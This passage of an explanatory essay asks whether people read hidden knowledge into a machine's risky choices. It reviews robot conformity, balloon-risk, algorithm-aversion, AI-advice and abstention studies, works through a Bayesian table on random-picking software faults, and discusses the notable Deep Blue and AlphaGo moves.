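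Some related experiments tested whether people conform to groups of robots that all give the same wrong answer. *The Robot Made Me Do It* (Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the conflicting results. In one experiment, people conformed to other people but not to robots. Others found that people did conform to robots, or that young children did while adults resisted. The robots were not gambling, so even the experiments that found conformity don't show that people would infer hidden knowledge from a machine's risk-taking.

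### A machine that does not mind losing

The inference from risk to knowledge seems to require an agent that dislikes losing. On their poster, Richardson and Jara-Ettinger leave open what people infer when agents they don't expect to be risk averse take risks. Machines are an obvious example, but they can lack risk aversion in different ways, which have opposite effects on the inference.

A program designed to win as many tokens as possible on average has no aversion to risk as such. Without information, it would still turn down every gamble in the box game, because the safe option gives 3 tokens and a blind pick yields at most 2 on average. A bet by this program would be better evidence of knowledge than a person's bet, since a person might gamble for the thrill. The inference therefore requires an agent that is trying to do well on average, but not one that fears loss.

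A program with some other goal is a bigger problem. Suppose its designers entered it in a contest that rewards only players who finish with 4 tokens. It should then gamble however many boxes there are, because finishing with 3 tokens earns no more than finishing with none. A program designed to try unlikely options to collect data might do the same. Jern and Kemp's shape game showed that people can't tell from a choice alone whether someone has unusual knowledge or unusual tastes. This is probably harder with machines, because most people have a fair idea of what a stranger wants from a bet but may have no idea what a program's designers wanted it to do.

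On the other hand, people may assume a machine has seen far more data than they have, and they are unlikely to suspect it of boredom, bravado or a gambling habit. Those are common explanations for foolish human bets, so ruling them out should strengthen the inference that the machine knows something. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI to humans when they consider it more capable and the task doesn't need tailoring to an individual. Forecasting a product's sales is one such task, and finding the box with the tokens seems similar. However, these studies measured whether people prefer AI or humans, not what they would infer from a machine's bet.

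### When the gamble may be a fault

A machine may also gamble because it is broken, and in the box game some faults would look exactly like extreme risk-taking. A program that picks at random will gamble 67% of the time when there are two risky boxes and one safe one, and about 99% of the time when there are 80 risky boxes and one safe one. Adding risky boxes makes the gamble worse, which helps to rule out a deliberate blind bet, but it also makes this kind of fault more likely to produce a risky choice.

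The table shows what an observer should conclude from a single 80-box gamble, depending on what they believe about machines without hidden knowledge. The calculations use a 50% prior probability that the machine has hidden knowledge and treat informed machines as always gambling. Copying is worthwhile if the probability in the last column is above about 75%.

| Belief about uninformed machines | How often they gamble | Likelihood ratio | Chance that this machine is informed |
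|---|---|---|---|
| 1% pick at random, the rest play safe | 1% | 101 | 99% |
| 10% pick at random, the rest play safe | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| Half always gamble by design, the rest play safe | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| All pick at random | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

An observer who thinks faults are rare should be nearly certain that the machine is informed, while one who thinks the machine is choosing at random should learn almost nothing from its choice.

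Repeating a gamble is also weaker evidence of knowledge when a machine does it. A person's slips are often independent, but a software fault can recur every time the program runs. In the earlier example, a second 80-box gamble raised the sceptical observer's probability of knowledge from 40% to 89%, but that probability would have stayed at 40% if the alternative explanation were a fault that always repeats. For the same reason, several machines making the same bet may add little evidence if they run the same software.

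### A robot that urged people to take risks

Hanoch and colleagues tested whether a robot could make people take more risks, though it took none itself. They analysed data from 179 psychology students, who each inflated 30 balloons on a computer. Each pump earned a penny, but if the balloon burst, the student lost the money from that balloon. Some students played alone. Others played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot that gave the instructions. For some of these students, Pepper then stayed silent. For the rest, it encouraged them to take risks, for instance by asking why they had stopped pumping.

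The median number of pumps among students whom the robot encouraged was 1.23 times that of students who played alone, and they burst 1.38 times as many balloons. Students with the silent robot behaved much like those who played alone. The analysis probably overstates the significance of the difference in pumps because it used a Poisson model, which usually understates how much people's totals vary. The difference in earnings is more reliable. Encouraged students earned about 1.2 times as much as those who played alone (p = 0.02).

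They earned more because the robot's encouragement was mostly good advice. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the 1st to the 128th, so someone who plans to stop after $k$ pumps earns on average

$$k \times \frac{128-k}{128}$$

pence per balloon. That is 23 pence for 30 pumps, 30 pence for 50 and a maximum of 32 pence for 64. The robot spoke up when a student stopped before 50 pumps, at which point pumping more would have paid better on average. (It also spoke after a balloon burst.) The experiment therefore doesn't show that people will follow a robot into a bad gamble.

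The students also probably didn't think the robot knew when the balloons would burst. Hanoch and colleagues did not report asking them about this, but they measured students' overall impression of the robot, including how intelligent it seemed. The encouraging robot scored 3.40 out of 5 and the silent one 3.34, so a higher opinion of the encouraging robot doesn't seem to explain its influence. The silent robot's lack of influence doesn't count against the inference view either, because that robot made no bets for students to interpret.

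### After the machine visibly fails

People might credit a machine with knowledge until they see it lose. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. The forecasts were of how well business students had done or how US states ranked for airline passengers. The model was more accurate than people in every study.

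Participants who had seen the model's forecasts alongside the true results were less likely to bet on it. This held even among those who had seen both forecasters perform, 83% of whom had seen the model do better. In the last study, 354 participants chose between the model and another participant. Those who had seen neither perform rated their confidence in the model at 3.30 out of 5 and in the person at 3.11. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 2.86 and in the person at 3.01. So people started with slightly more confidence in the machine, as assumed in the case for a stronger inference, but lost this preference when they saw it make ordinary errors.

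Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out that the finding concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err, though other researchers cite it as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Someone who assumes this has reason to think a machine's error is more likely to recur than a person's.

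The average aversion to AI also seems small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 participants and found an average effect of d = −0.21. If responses are normally distributed, a random person judging AI would be less favourable than a random person judging the alternative about 56% of the time. They also found that aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) combined 287 results and found that acceptance depends on AI's capability, its role, the scope of its expertise and how human it seems. People may therefore respond differently to a machine that bets on its own account than to a forecasting tool.

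Abandoning a machine after one loss can be a mistake if an informed agent could also have lost. In the box game, an informed agent never picks an empty box, so a single loss proves that the agent was guessing. Outside the laboratory, an informed agent's long shots can fail. Suppose that they succeed 60% of the time and an ignorant agent's succeed 5% of the time. One loss then multiplies the odds that the agent is informed by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, so an observer who was 93% sure that the agent was informed should still be about 85% sure. If people react to a machine's failed bet as they did to the model's forecasting errors, they will probably give up on the machine too soon.

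### Bank customers and an AI with real data

An AI can have something very like hidden knowledge. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained an AI on more than a million personal loans, and it predicted with 73% accuracy whether borrowers would default on other loans. The researchers then tested whether customers of a large German savings bank would follow its advice.

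The 130 customers in the analysis decided whether to invest 100 euros in each of ten real loans, first alone and then after receiving advice. At least one customer in ten would receive the actual outcome of one randomly chosen decision. One group heard that the advice came from an AI. A second group heard that it came from a banker working with the AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

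The AI and the banker working with it gave identical advice on four of the loans. On these, customers' final decisions matched the advice 68% of the time when it came from the AI and 79% of the time when it came from the banker. This difference was significant (p < 0.05) in a simple test that treats each customer's four decisions as independent. The difference across all ten loans remained significant when Yang and colleagues accounted for the fact that each customer made several decisions. Customers followed the banker's advice about as much whether or not they knew about the AI.

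The banker's involvement mattered more for riskier investments. This fits poorly with the idea that people readily credit machines with hidden knowledge, because such knowledge should matter most when the risk is high. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people followed the banker because of emotional trust, and found no evidence that they thought the banker's involvement improved the advice.

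The study is limited evidence about extreme risks. The AI advised customers rather than investing for itself, and following its advice could mean turning down a loan. Customers took part in autumn 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released, and attitudes may have changed since.

### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

A machine can also signal knowledge by giving advice only when it is confident. Its advice should then be more credible, much as a bet is more informative if the agent could have played safe. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people reason this way.

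Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 participants make eight personal finance decisions with an AI's help. In one group, the AI advised on every decision. The other group read that the AI would make a recommendation when it judged its input would be beneficial. In fact, it withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions, displaying only a message that no advice was available. On the last two decisions, both groups received sound advice, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to the option the AI recommended.

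| Participants | Switched, AI always advised | Switched, AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38% | 53% |
| The other 340 | 73% | 68% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between these groups (p = 0.016 with controls). The increase among self-rated experts could mean that they took the AI's selectiveness as a sign of knowledge. If so, their confidence in its recommendations should have risen too. Wolczynski and colleagues found no significant evidence that abstention raised experts' confidence in the AI more than other people's (2.8 points on a 100-point scale, p = 0.49).

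The test doesn't rule out a modest effect. Judging from the reported p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a 5-point fall to an 11-point rise. The comparison also couldn't detect an increase in confidence that both groups shared, although switching fell among the other participants, which gives little reason to expect one.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue instead that selective advice spared self-rated experts some of the effort of reconciling the AI's judgement with their own. Experts did report less mental effort, but in the statistical model this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point increase in their switching. The unexplained remainder may partly reflect chance, since the expert group was small.

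Even a clear result would be only indirect evidence of how people interpret a machine's extreme risks. The AI lost nothing if its advice was wrong, so it took no risk by speaking up, unlike someone who gambles on 80 boxes. Participants had also read why the AI sometimes stayed silent, so they didn't have to infer for themselves what its choices revealed.

### Two moves that looked like mistakes

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Late in the first game, which it was losing, it made a rook move that seemed pointless. Kasparov's team reportedly concluded that the computer had looked far enough ahead to see that the more natural move also lost. But according to Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), a bug had made Deep Blue pick a move at random when it failed to settle on one.

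The move is on record, but its cause and its effect on Kasparov are less certain. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, attributed the move to a bug when he spoke to Silver many years later. Campbell was in a good position to know, but the explanation depends on his account. Silver also suggests that the move led Kasparov to overestimate the computer and to resign the second game in a position that he might have drawn. Silver is interpreting what Kasparov was thinking, and Kasparov had other reasons to be impressed by the computer's play in that game.

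The opposite happened in March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals would hardly ever play. Commentators on the live broadcast were baffled, and one thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to admire the move. The commentators' first reaction is much better documented than the Deep Blue story because the broadcast recorded it.

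DeepMind's researchers said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. An observer can't infer knowledge from that rarity alone, because a malfunctioning program could often make moves that people almost never make.

Neither case closely matches the box game. In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board, so any hidden knowledge would be better analysis rather than private information. The observers were also experts who already knew that the machine was strong. Even with AlphaGo, a strange move was not a reliable sign of insight. Two games later, AlphaGo answered an unexpected, brilliant move by Lee with several odd moves that were mistakes, and it lost the game.
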